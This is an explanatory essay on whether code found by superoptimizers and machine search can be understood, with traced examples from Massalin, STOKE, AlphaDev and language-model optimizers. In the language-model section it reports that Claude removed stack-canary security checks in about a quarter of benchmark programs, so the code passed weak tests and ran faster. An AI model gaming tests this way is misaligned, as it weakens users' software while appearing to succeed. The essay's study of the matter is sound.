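# Readable but unexplained code from superoptimizers and machine search

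## What machine-found code is, and what a reader can know about it

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. It is one form of machine search, which is any automated search that generates many candidate programs and scores them by tests or measurements. The resulting code may be only a few instructions long, and a person who knows the instructions can follow each one without seeing why the whole gives the right answer.

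Here is one such program for the Motorola 68020, a 1980s processor. It works on three registers, d0, d1 and d2, which are 32-bit storage cells inside the processor.

```
sub.l   d1,d0     subtract d1 from d0
subx.l  d2,d2     subtract d2, and the carry flag, from d2
and.l   d2,d0     keep a 1 in d0 only where d2 also has a 1
add.l   d1,d0     add d1 to d0
```

Suppose d0 holds 5 and d1 holds 9. The first line subtracts 9 from 5, so d0 wraps round to $2^{32} - 4$ and the processor sets the carry flag, a bit that records that the subtraction borrowed. The second line subtracts both d2 and the carry from d2, which gives −1 whatever d2 held before, stored as thirty-two 1s. The third line therefore leaves d0 unchanged. The fourth adds 9, and d0 wraps round again to 5. If d0 holds 9 and d1 holds 5 instead, the subtraction doesn't borrow, so d2 becomes 0, the third line clears d0, and the fourth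 puts 5 there.

The program returns the smaller of two numbers. Anyone can repeat the trace with another pair and get the right answer again without knowing why subtracting, clearing some bits and then adding produces the smaller number.

### How the search works

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described the first program of this kind, and the four lines above are among its results. The user supplies an ordinary machine-language program for the wanted function, which serves as the specification, a precise statement of what the code must do but not how. The superoptimizer then generates every sequence of the permitted instructions in order of length, starting with single instructions and skipping sequences that a shorter one could replace. It runs each candidate on a few chosen inputs and stops at the first whose outputs all match those of the user's program.

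The method is practical only because most wrong programs fail on the first or second input, which let Massalin's version test 50,000 programs a second. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, and searches for twelve-instruction programs took several hours. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, attributed the method to "sheer dumb luck". Later searches are more selective and have been applied to a much wider range of problems, from the sorting routines of DeepMind's AlphaDev to algorithms for training neural networks.

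Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, writes 90% of the company's code. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026, adds that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, though no part of it fully autonomously. The people who oversee that work have to decide which kinds of legibility they need from it. Legibility is how far people can know what they need to know about an artifact.

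### The machine in brief

A few facts about processors are enough to follow most short machine-found programs. Take two registers, a and b, and the task of swapping their contents if they are out of order, so that a ends up with the smaller number. The obvious program uses a third register, t, as a temporary store:

```
compare a with b
if a was not greater, jump to DONE
copy a to t
copy b to a
copy t to b
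DONE
```

The comparison changes neither number. It sets flags, single bits in the processor that record how the comparison came out. The second line is a conditional branch: depending on the flags, the processor either goes on to the next line or jumps to another place in the program. A second version has no branch:

```
copy a to t
compare a with b
if a was greater, copy b to a
if a was greater, copy t to b
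```

Its last two lines are conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. The processor always runs all four lines, but the last two do nothing if a is not greater than b. If a holds 9 and b holds 5, t receives 9, a receives 5, and b receives the 9 from t. A reader can easily see that t saves the old value of a before the third line overwrites it. Without the first line, b would receive whatever t happened to contain.

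Programmers avoid branches because they can be slow. A modern processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, a technique called pipelining. At a conditional branch it guesses which instructions come next, and if the guess is wrong it discards the work it did on them. Cox notes that wrong guesses slow processors more as pipelines have deepened, and lists finding branch-free sequences as an important use of a superoptimizer. Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner used one to remove branches from the output of gcc, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions).

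The last fact concerns negative numbers. A register holds bits and nothing else, and whether they stand for a negative number depends on how the program treats them. Under the usual convention, two's complement, the top bit of a 32-bit number counts as $-2^{31}$ and the other bits keep their ordinary values:

$$\text{value} = -b_{31}\,2^{31} + \sum_{i=0}^{30} b_i\,2^i$$

Thirty-two 1s then mean −1. The same bits mean 4,294,967,295 when read as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. Addition and subtraction produce the same bits under either reading, so the same instructions work for both. The result of a comparison depends on the reading, because this pattern is smaller than 3 when signed and far larger when unsigned. Massalin's program finds the minimum of unsigned numbers, so it returns 3 when given −1 and 3.

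### Seven questions about a piece of code

Someone who claims to understand a program may be able to answer any or all of these:

- What does each line do?
- What does the whole compute?
- Is it correct, meaning that it meets its specification on every allowed input?
- Why is it correct?
- Is it fast, and if so why?
- Where does it stop working?
- Where did it come from?

Code is readable line by line if a reader can say what each line does and trace the code on a given input. To know why the code is correct, a reader needs what programmers would call the reason, an argument that shows the code is correct and that they can use to predict what a change would break.

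With ordinary code the answers tend to arrive together. Suppose a programmer wants the largest number in a list and writes this loop:

```
set largest to the first number
for each later number x:
    if x is greater than largest, set largest to x
```

Before writing the code, the programmer had the idea of remembering the largest number seen so far. After every step, `largest` holds the largest of the numbers read up to that point, so after the last step it holds the largest of all. This shows that the loop is correct and why. The loop makes one comparison for each number after the first, and any method that skipped a number might miss the largest. The loop fails on an empty list, which has no first number. A non-empty list is therefore a precondition, a fact that must already hold when the code starts. The programmer can usually answer six or seven of the questions straight away, having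 used the answers to write the code. But programmers do get these things wrong, and plenty of human code is copied from people who never explained it.

The user of a superoptimizer knows what the whole program is meant to compute, having supplied the specification, and can read each instruction in the processor's manual. The user also learns that no shorter program can be built from the permitted instructions, which human authors seldom know about their own code. Every shorter sequence failed at least one test, and a single failure proves a sequence wrong. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a program is right, because it may still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Massalin checked the results by hand and reported never having found an incorrect one.

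A shorter program is not necessarily faster, either. When Massalin excluded conditional jumps from a search for a program that computes the absolute value (a number without its sign), the superoptimizer found one with five instructions. The classical method takes three, but Massalin thought the longer program might be faster on some machines.

The record of the search that produced the four-line minimum is complete but almost useless to a reader. The search returned this program because it passed and every earlier candidate had failed. Nobody wrote the code from an idea, so a reader has no reasoning to consult and lacks most of what they would need to say where the code stops working or how to change it safely.

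Obfuscated code has been deliberately scrambled, with meaningless names or needless steps, so that a reader cannot tell what the individual lines do. It usually began as an ordinary program that an ordinary programmer understood, and with enough patience or the right tools a reader can often recover something like the original. Nobody scrambled Massalin's four lines, which are already as plain as the instruction set allows.

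### Whether understanding can be written down

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that even when people write a program, the understanding of it is in their heads rather than in the text. He called this understanding a theory and considered it the main product of programming, with the program text and documentation as by-products. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part of the text corresponds to something in the world that the program deals with, say why each part is as it is, and see how to change the program to meet a new demand.

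Naur's main evidence is a story about two groups of compiler writers. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities discussed at length in the documentation and would have wrecked the design's simplicity. Group A saw the trouble at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but shapeless additions had made it useless.

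According to Naur, better documentation would not have solved this. Fitting a new demand into an old program depends on seeing how the two are alike, and he held that this kind of likeness, like that between faces or tunes, cannot be reduced to rules. He therefore argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that reviving it from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". The essayist codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, had once taken Naur to be making a weaker claim, that the program itself bears out the theory in its structure, but found on re-reading that he does not mean this. Barn and Clark, who re-appraised the paper for modern software engineering, conclude that theory should underpin the design process and that this calls for new tools.

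By this standard the four-line minimum was dead on arrival, since no team ever held its theory. Yet Massalin did supply one afterwards, and it fits beside the code as a set of comments. Call the starting values X, in d0, and Y, in d1:

| Instruction | If Y is greater than X | If Y is not greater than X |
|---|---|---|
| `sub.l d1,d0` | d0 = X − Y, carry = 1 | d0 = X − Y, carry = 0 |
| `subx.l d2,d2` | d2 = all 1s | d2 = all 0s |
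| `and.l d2,d0` | d0 = X − Y | d0 = 0 |
| `add.l d1,d0` | d0 = X | d0 = Y |

The table covers every pair of unsigned numbers in two columns, so it is very nearly a proof. It also shows why the program works. The second instruction spreads the carry flag across a whole register, the third uses it to keep or erase the difference X − Y, and adding Y then gives X or Y. A reader who has seen this can follow Massalin's program for the larger of two numbers without much effort, since it replaces the "and" with an "or" and adds the carry in at the end.

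Another of Massalin's results shows how far a short derivation can reach. Binary-coded decimal gives each decimal digit four bits of its own, so a two-digit number with digits H and L sits in a byte as $16H + L$, and the task is to turn it into $10H + L$. The superoptimizer found six instructions that copy the number, blank out the low digit in the copy, shift the copy right by three places (which divides it by 8) and subtract it three times. Massalin worked out why this succeeds:

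$$(16H + L) - 3 \cdot \frac{16H}{8} = 16H + L - 6H = 10H + L$$

In a later search, for an eight-digit converter, the first six instructions did the same thing to four pairs of digits at once, which Massalin found amazing. This works because the amount subtracted in each byte, $6H$, is never more than the $16H + L$ already there, so no byte has to borrow from its neighbour.

So comments and proofs can record much of the knowledge that Naur placed in the programmer's head. Tests can record some of it too, since stored inputs and expected outputs will expose many bad changes without explaining them. Naur partly concedes the point about comments. In his second case, a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production, the programmers who diagnosed faults relied on the annotated program text as well as their own knowledge. He also drew his conclusion about "certain kinds of large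 programs", whose purposes keep changing. A table and a few lines of algebra can cover most of what there is to know about four instructions with a fixed specification.

They leave out the first of the abilities Naur described, knowing how the code relates to the world. Massalin's table holds for unsigned numbers, but it doesn't show whether the numbers in a particular program are unsigned. If they are temperatures that can fall below zero, the four instructions will give wrong answers, so whoever uses the instructions has to know what the numbers stand for.

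## Reading a superoptimized program line by line

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer was too slow to find the four-line minimum. It expressed every output bit as a logical formula of the input bits, and accepted a candidate only if its formulas matched those of the user's program. A match proves that two programs agree on every input. But even the formula for an addition can have about $2^{31}$ terms. This version tested only about 40 programs a second and could search no further than three instructions in a reasonable time.

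### The search for signum

The faster version ran each candidate instead. Massalin's main example is signum, a function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Massalin wrote it in C, compiled it to machine code and chose which instructions the search could use. The superoptimizer tried candidates from shortest to longest. It ran each one on −1000, 0 and 456, then on every whole number from −1024 to 1024, and dropped it at the first wrong answer.

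The first three test values quickly eliminate any program that always gives the same answer, gives answers of only one sign, or returns its input unchanged. Before running a candidate, the superoptimizer checked it against a table of wasteful sequences such as "copy X to Y, copy Y to X", whose second instruction does nothing. The shortest program can't contain such a sequence, so the search can safely reject any candidate that does. Massalin could fill the table by hand or have the slow logical test find the equivalent sequences.

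If there are 100 permitted instructions, counting each choice of registers separately, there are 100 million possible four-instruction programs. Testing them all takes 29 days at 40 a second, and 33 minutes at the faster version's 50,000 a second. Each additional instruction multiplies the time by 100, so even the faster test soon becomes too slow. In the several hours that Massalin reported for a twelve-instruction program, the machine could test roughly a billion candidates. A billion is about $5.6^{12}$, so pruning must have left an average of only about six choices for each instruction. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, note that Massalin reached this length only by restricting the search to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction.

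### Tracing signum

Massalin's C compiler turned signum into nine instructions. Most assembly programmers would use comparisons and jumps, which by Massalin's estimate typically takes eight, and clever ones can do it in six. The superoptimizer found four:

```
add.l   d0,d0     double d0, which moves its top bit into the carry flag
subx.l  d1,d1     subtract d1, and the carry flag, from d1
negx.l  d0        replace d0 with 0 - d0 - carry
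addx.l  d1,d1     add d1, and the carry flag, to d1
```

The input x starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1. Each instruction also overwrites the carry flag. Additions set it to 1 if the result is too big for 32 bits, and subtractions set it to 1 if they borrow. Negx counts as a subtraction, since it subtracts from zero.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = 14, carry = 0 |
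| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = 9, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = −14, carry = 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

All three answers are right, but a reader could fill in this table and still be puzzled by the 9. The third instruction is there only for the carry it produces, and nothing uses the 9 it leaves in d0.

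The reason the program works is easier to see with two letters. Let s be the top bit of x, which is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. The first instruction moves s into the carry flag and the second turns it into −s in d1. Let c be the carry after the third instruction, which is 1 unless x is zero. The last instruction doubles −s and adds c:

$$\text{signum}(x) = c - 2s$$

This gives 1 − 2 = −1 for a negative number, 0 − 0 = 0 for zero and 1 − 0 = 1 for a positive number.

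### The input that the explanation passes over

Massalin explains the program in the same steps, writing that negx sets the carry "if and only if d0 was nonzero". But by the time negx runs, d0 holds 2x, not x, and one nonzero number doubles to zero in 32 bits. That number is $-2^{31}$, the most negative number, stored as a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. Doubling it pushes the only 1 out of the register.

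| Instruction | x = $-2^{31}$ |
|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = 0, carry = 1 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1, carry = 1 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = −1, carry = 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1 |

The answer is still right, but d0 was zero when negx ran, so the carry came from the borrow in the line above. The negx instruction computed 0 − 0 − 1, which is below zero, so it borrowed too. In general, negx borrows if 2x is nonzero or if x was negative, and every number except zero meets at least one of those conditions. Massalin's sentence is true if "d0" means the number the program started with, but it doesn't mention that the carry has two possible sources.

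The gap matters to anyone who wants to change the program. The 68020 also has a neg instruction, which ignores the incoming carry and sets the flag exactly when the number it negates isn't zero. Massalin's sentence appears to describe this behavior, so a reader who relied on it would expect neg to work just as well. With neg in the third line, the program returns −2 for one of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs and the correct answer for all the others. It also passes every test that Massalin used for signum. If neg was among the permitted instructions and the search had reached this version first, the search would have printed it, and only Massalin's check by hand could have caught the mistake.

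For the Intel 8086, which had 16-bit registers, Massalin gives a three-instruction version:

```
cwd               fill dx with copies of the top bit of ax
neg  ax           negate ax and set the carry if it wasn't zero
adc  dx,dx        add dx, and the carry flag, to dx
```

A plain neg is safe here because the first instruction gets the sign without changing ax, which still holds x when neg runs. The 68020 program has an awkward case because it gets the sign by doubling its only copy of the number.

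### Explanations that arrive after the code

Someone who has worked through signum will find some of the other results much easier to read. This is the jump-free absolute value:

```
move.l  d0,d1     copy d0 to d1
add.l   d1,d1     double d1
subx.l  d1,d1     subtract d1, and the carry flag, from d1
eor.l   d1,d0     flip each bit of d0 where d1 has a 1
sub.l   d1,d0     subtract d1 from d0
```

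The second and third lines are the opening of signum, so they leave −1 (thirty-two 1s in binary) in d1 if x is negative and 0 if it isn't. If x is negative, the fourth line flips every bit, which gives −x − 1, and the fifth subtracts −1, which gives −x. If x isn't negative, the last two lines change nothing. The most negative number is again an exception, and the program returns it unchanged because its positive counterpart doesn't fit in 32 bits.

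Massalin noticed several such idioms, short sequences that recurred in different programs. One was this way of extracting a sign, and another was the subtract, mask and add of the four-line minimum, which selects one of two values depending on a third. Massalin thought that a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together was more interesting than the programs themselves, and hoped to compile a list of idioms that people could join into longer programs.

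One explanation covers most of the 18-instruction converter from eight decimal digits to binary. Its first six instructions are the two-digit routine that Massalin had already explained, and the rest follows the same plan with bigger pieces. At each stage H and L stand for the higher and lower of two neighbouring numbers, which the program combines into one:

| Instructions | What it combines | Calculation |
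|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | pairs of digits, in four bytes | $16H + L - 6H = 10H + L$ |
| 7 to 14 | pairs of two-digit numbers, in two 16-bit halves | $256H + L - 128H - 32H + 4H = 100H + L$ |
| 15 to 18 | the two four-digit numbers | $65536H + L - 55536H = 10000H + L$ |

Given the digits 12345678, the program has 12, 34, 56 and 78 after the first stage, 1234 and 5678 after the second, and 12,345,678 at the end. The multiplier in the last stage is the hexadecimal number D8F0 in the code, according to *ASPLOS* (Torek, 1988), a newsgroup post that copied out Massalin's listings. D8F0 is 65,536 − 10,000, but it looks arbitrary to a reader who hasn't noticed this. Massalin states what the last stage computes but doesn't explain the number.

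This was the longest program the superoptimizer produced, and Massalin built it in three stages. No search covered all eighteen instructions together, so there may be a shorter converter. Building it in stages also made it easier to explain, since Massalin knew the purpose of each stage in advance. A reader given only the eighteen instructions would have to work out where each stage ends.

### Objections, and the searches that followed

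By the 1990s, people were citing the superoptimizer as evidence that machines beat humans at this kind of work. Hyde (1997) objected on a programming newsgroup that the shortest program isn't always the fastest, that the computation needed for the search grows very rapidly, and that the search covers only a small subset of the instructions. Hyde also reported writing an equally good signum by hand in about 18 hours.

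Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001) partly agreed about speed in *Denali*. They wrote that the shortest program would also be the fastest on Massalin's processor, but not necessarily on processors that start several instructions at once. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, had already found a shorter program that used an instruction outside Massalin's subset. Massalin's program for multiplying by 625 has seven instructions. The 68020's lea instruction normally calculates memory addresses but can also multiply by 5. Since 625 is $5^4$, four lea instructions and two copy instructions are enough, for a total of six. "Shortest" therefore means shortest among programs built from the instructions that someone thought to include, and a reader of the seven-instruction program can't tell from the code that lea was missing from the search.

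Later superoptimizers changed how the search works, what it may return, or both. Granlund and Kenner's GNU superoptimizer still searches exhaustively, but it skips instructions that couldn't be useful, such as one that reads the carry flag before anything has set it. It prints all the shortest programs it finds. For IBM's RS/6000 processor, it printed six two-instruction programs that test whether a number is at least zero. It also found jump-free programs of at most three instructions for all sixteen kinds of comparison it was given, although some of the processor's architects had believed that many of these programs didn't exist. Granlund and Kenner picked the best results and added them to gcc by hand.

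Joshi and colleagues' Denali starts from the calculation the user wants and a file of human-written algebraic facts. For example, given 4r + 1, it uses the fact that 4 is $2^2$ to find that a shift by two places can do the multiplication. It uses another fact to find that a single Alpha processor instruction can do both the multiplication and the addition. Denali keeps all the equivalent forms, then uses a solver to look for a program that finishes within a given number of processor cycles. The output is straight-line code close to the fastest possible. An engineer can trace a reason for the code because it follows from the listed facts, but Denali can't find a trick that depends on a fact nobody supplied.

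In *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), Bansal and Aiken ran the slow search in advance. They collected short instruction sequences from compiled programs, generated every x86 sequence of up to three instructions within certain limits on registers and constants, and looked for faster equivalents. The output was a database of replacement rules that an optimizer can look up in seconds. Some small array-processing routines ran between 1.7 and 10 times as fast, and whole programs ran 1 to 5% faster.

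Bansal and Aiken, unlike Massalin, did see errors get past their tests. They found some pairs of sequences that agreed on all 18 test states but failed an exact logical check, almost always because the calculation had lost some bits. The faulty signum fails for the same reason, since doubling loses the top bit. Souper, a superoptimizer for the LLVM compiler system, checks every result with a solver. *PrediPrune* (2025) describes how Souper takes a calculation that produces an integer, generates from a few to several hundred possible replacements, and keeps one only if the solver validates it and its estimated running time is lower. *Souper* (2017) reports that people have added some of the tool's discoveries to LLVM by hand.

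Schkufza and colleagues gave up trying everything. Their program, STOKE, makes random changes to a piece of code and gives each version a cost, which combines the number of wrong output bits on test inputs with an estimate of the running time. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost from $c$ to $c^*$, STOKE accepts it with probability

$$e^{-\beta(c^* - c)}$$

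where β is a constant that sets how strict the search is. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from programs that no single change can improve. A random search can't show that nothing better exists, but this one can draw on most of the nearly 400 instructions of a modern x86 processor.

STOKE's best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a routine that the OpenSSL cryptography library uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. STOKE's version has 11 instructions, 16 lines fewer than gcc's at full optimization, and runs 1.6 times as fast. It is also slightly faster than the experts' handwritten version. The listing shows the main reason for the speedup over gcc, whose code does four multiplications and combines the results, while STOKE's uses one instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. The listing also contains `mov edx, edx`, which is necessary even though it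 appears only to copy a register to itself. On this processor, writing to the lower 32 bits of a register sets the upper 32 to zero, and the rest of the routine depends on those zeros.

### Language models as superoptimizers

Superoptimizers that use a solver to prove each result correct can still take hours, so programmers run them offline and on small stretches of code, according to *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026). Language models can propose changes to much longer programs. For *SuperCoder* (2025), Wei, Suresh and colleagues collected 8,072 assembly programs, averaging 130 lines and including loops, and asked 23 models to improve on gcc's most optimized output. The best model, Claude Opus 4, produced code that passed the tests for 51.5% of the evaluation programs, with an average speedup of 1.43 times, counting every failure as no change. The researchers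 then trained a small model by trial and error, rewarding it with the measured speedup only if its code passed every test. It passed on 95% of the programs with an average speedup of 1.46 times, which rose to 1.93 when they took the best of eight attempts.

Some of this code is easier to understand than Massalin's. Claude replaced a loop that counted the 1s in a number with popcnt, an x86 instruction that does the same thing, so a reader can find the reason for the change in the processor's manual. Other changes are easy to follow but still a bad idea. In roughly a quarter of the programs, Claude removed the stack canary, a value that compiled code places in memory and later checks to detect whether data has overrun its allotted space. Wei and colleagues had about nine tests for each program. Tests with ordinary inputs don't cause an overrun, so the programs pass without the check and do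 less work. A person comparing the two listings could see that the check was missing, but would need to know its purpose to object.

*AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to an agent, a language model that can run tools and revise its work over many steps. The agent edits compiled code for AMD's graphics processors without access to the source. It sped up 29 of 30 benchmark kernels (small, heavily used routines), with an average speedup of 1.35 times. The averages for two groups of kernels from production software were 1.09 and 1.18. AsmEvo accepts an edit only if the new code's results match the original's on the tested inputs, allowing small differences in fractional numbers. It also stores the reasoning behind each accepted edit, which helps a reader more than a list of failed candidates would. But the checks cover only the code and its speed, so a good edit can come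 with a wrong explanation.

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) also required a proof. Their agents wrote faster versions of functions in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and had to prove that each new version always gives the same result as the original. They succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. The average speedup was 1.85 times but the median was only 1.12, so a few large gains account for much of the average. One function found the length of the longest increasing sequence within a list by trying the possibilities recursively. The agent's version stored partial results in a table. To prove the two equal, the agent had to explain how the table entries relate to the original recursion, which is much of what a human reader would want to know. When the researchers moved 17 real applications into Lean, the agents' changes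 sped up 47 of 51 usage scenarios, with an average speedup of 1.12 times across all of them.

Massalin had found a superoptimizer most useful for a more modest job, helping an assembly programmer improve small sections of code while keeping "the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". Massalin wrote the C library's printf function in 500 bytes this way, with help from another optimizing program. If nobody can explain a four-line piece, a maintainer can put back the ordinary code that served as its specification. This also works for larger pieces, as long as someone keeps the original. Ye and colleagues use the old function as the specification for the new one, so a maintainer who can't follow the faster new version can still read the old one to see what the code has to compute.

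## Finding out why a sorting routine found by AlphaDev works

In June 2023, DeepMind published several short sorting routines written by AlphaDev, a machine search program that produces assembly code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) described the search and explained one of the tricks it found. The best-known routines sort exactly three, four or five numbers. They matter because a general sorting function splits a long list into ever smaller pieces, then calls routines like these on the smallest ones. Their specification is very simple, since they only have to return the same numbers in ascending order.

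### Assembly writing as a game

Mankowitz and colleagues treated writing a routine as a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program and adds one x86 instruction per turn. After each turn, the game runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs, compares the outputs with the correct ones and gives a reward for correctness. It also rewards speed, either by penalizing each instruction or by timing the program on real processors. The player has a limited number of turns and wins by producing a program that is correct and fast. The game is hard to learn because a single wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise good program.

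AlphaDev learned to find sorting routines much as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess and Go. A neural network takes in the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running it. It outputs a probability for each possible next instruction and a prediction of the reward still to come. AlphaDev uses both to search a tree of possible continuations. The search first tries instructions with high probabilities and gradually shifts towards those with high predicted rewards. AlphaDev then picks the next instruction, favoring those the search tried most often. Training afterwards moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, so later searches spend less time on unpromising programs.

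Like Massalin, the researchers ruled out some useless programs in advance. AlphaDev couldn't make two comparisons in a row, for example, because the second would overwrite the flags from the first. Training took at most two days. These are the lengths of the programs it found when the reward was for short code:

| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 | 17 | 18 |
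| exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| exactly 5 | 42 | 46 |
| up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

The savings are larger in the last three rows because the human version contains a complete separate routine for each length. AlphaDev's program for up to four numbers sorts the first three, if there are that many, and then inserts the fourth if there is one. This takes less code because inserting a number into a sorted list is easier than sorting four from scratch.

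Mankowitz and colleagues also proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort exactly three numbers. The search covered about $10^{32}$ programs and took more than three days even with pruning, and the method is infeasible for four numbers. As with Massalin's searches, such a proof applies only to programs built from the permitted instructions.

The researchers also tried random changes like STOKE's. This method failed to find the shortest routines when it started from an empty program, but it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five numbers when it started from a good human program. The new routines must therefore be reachable from the human ones by small edits. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) jokes that AlphaDev "deletes stuff at random to see if it breaks". This describes the random method better than AlphaDev, which builds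 each program from nothing, but it suggests that a reader can look for the trick by comparing AlphaDev's routine with the human one and asking why the missing instruction wasn't needed.

### Sorting networks

The human benchmarks for fixed lengths are sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that sort any input of a given length. Diagrams show each number travelling along a horizontal wire, with vertical links called comparators between pairs of wires. A comparator puts the smaller of its two numbers on the upper wire and the larger on the lower one. The list of comparisons never depends on the numbers, so the program needs no branches.

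One network for three numbers has these comparators:

1. Order the middle and bottom wires.
2. Order the top and bottom wires.
3. Order the top and middle wires.

After the second comparator the largest number must be on the bottom wire, and the third puts the other two in order.

On an x86 processor, a comparator is normally the four-instruction branch-free swap described earlier. Each number also needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it. A network with $k$ comparators for $n$ numbers therefore takes $4k + 2n$ instructions. The standard networks for three, four and five numbers have 3, 5 and 9 comparators, so they take 18, 28 and 46 instructions, the same as the human benchmarks in the table.

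### Tracing the three-element routine

Justine, who writes a C library, published a working version of the three-element routine. Leaving out the three loads and three stores, it has 11 instructions:

```
 1  mov     rdx,rax     copy rdx to rax
 2  cmp     rdx,rsi     compare rsi with rdx
 3  cmovl   rsi,rax     if rsi was less, copy rsi to rax
 4  cmovl   rdx,rsi     if rsi was less, copy rdx to rsi
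 5  mov     rcx,rdx     copy rcx to rdx
 6  cmp     rcx,rsi     compare rsi with rcx
 7  cmovl   rsi,rdx     if rsi was less, copy rsi to rdx
 8  cmovl   rcx,rsi     if rsi was less, copy rcx to rsi
 9  cmp     rax,rdx     compare rdx with rax
10  cmovge  rax,rcx     if rdx was not less, copy rax to rcx
11  cmovl   rax,rdx     if rdx was less, copy rax to rdx
```

The numbers start in rcx, rdx and rsi, and finish in the same registers in ascending order. The fourth register, rax, is temporary storage. Lines 1 to 4 are one comparator and lines 5 to 8 are another. The third comparator, in lines 9 to 11, has no copy at the beginning.

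For the input (3, 1, 2), the registers change as follows:

| After line | rcx | rdx | rsi | rax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The answer is right, but after line 8 there are two 3s among the three registers that will hold the result. The 3 in rcx is out of date. Line 10 replaces it with 1, and a reader might wonder what happens when line 10 does nothing. The input (1, 3, 2) is such a case:

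| After line | rcx | rdx | rsi | rax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

This time rcx never changes, and the number it held at the start is the one it should hold at the end.

### Why the copy isn't needed

We call the three inputs a, b and c. After line 4, rax holds the smaller of b and c (L), and rsi holds the larger (H). Lines 5 to 8 compare a with H. They put the larger in rsi, which now holds the largest of the three inputs, and the smaller (t) in rdx.

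Only t and L remain, and the smaller of them belongs in rcx. An ordinary comparator would first copy t to rcx and then replace it with L if L turned out to be smaller. AlphaDev's routine leaves a in rcx instead, and there are two cases to check:

- If t is not less than L, line 10 copies L to rcx, so the old contents don't matter.
- If t is less than L, then t can't be H, because H is at least as big as L. But t is always either a or H, so it must be a, and rcx already holds a.

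Mankowitz and colleagues give the same reason in a table. They treat the last two comparators as one operation on three values A, B and C. The ordinary version computes min(A, B, C) as its first output, and AlphaDev's computes min(A, B). The comparator before them has already ensured that B is no larger than C (L and H in the notation above), so AlphaDev's version can leave out C. The researchers call this the swap move. They also describe a copy move, which saves an instruction in the routine for eight numbers. It involves four values A, B, C and D, and it works because earlier comparators ensure that D is at least min(A, C).

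Justine put the missing copy back to show that the routine is correct with or without it, and wrote that the line "looks like it's doing something, but it's actually doing nothing". The copy does change rcx from 3 to 2 on (3, 1, 2), but line 10 then overwrites the 2. In the cases where line 10 does nothing, the copy replaces a with an equal number.

We can also predict from this explanation which changes are dangerous. Line 10 acts when rdx is "not less" than rax. A programmer could safely change this to "greater" in an ordinary comparator, where it doesn't matter which of two equal numbers goes where, but not here. The argument that t must be a depends on t being strictly less than L, and if t equals L, t might be H instead. For the input (3, 2, 2), L, H and t are all 2, so the changed line 10 does nothing and the routine returns (3, 2, 3), losing one of the 2s. The faulty routine still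 sorts every input with three different numbers, so tests without repeated numbers would miss the fault.

By the same argument, the saving depends on the processor. An x86 conditional move overwrites one of the registers it chooses between, so a comparator has to make a copy first. The equivalent instruction on ARM64 processors writes the result to a third register. Justine's ARM64 version has three comparisons, six of these selections and no copies. Its last step still uses the old value of a, but using t instead would take the same number of instructions.

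### A fragment without its precondition

When DeepMind's results came out, Justine first tried the assembly fragment that the company had published to illustrate the swap move. The fragment covers only the last two comparators. Justine translated it into runnable code, entered (3, 1, 2) and got back (2, 1, 3). The explanation turned up in a comment in the C++ version of the code. The function puts three values in order "under the assumption that" the last two "are already ordered". Justine complained that the paper and DeepMind's blog post should have made it clearer that this was a building block rather than a complete sorting function. The paper does state the precondition in its explanation of the swap move.

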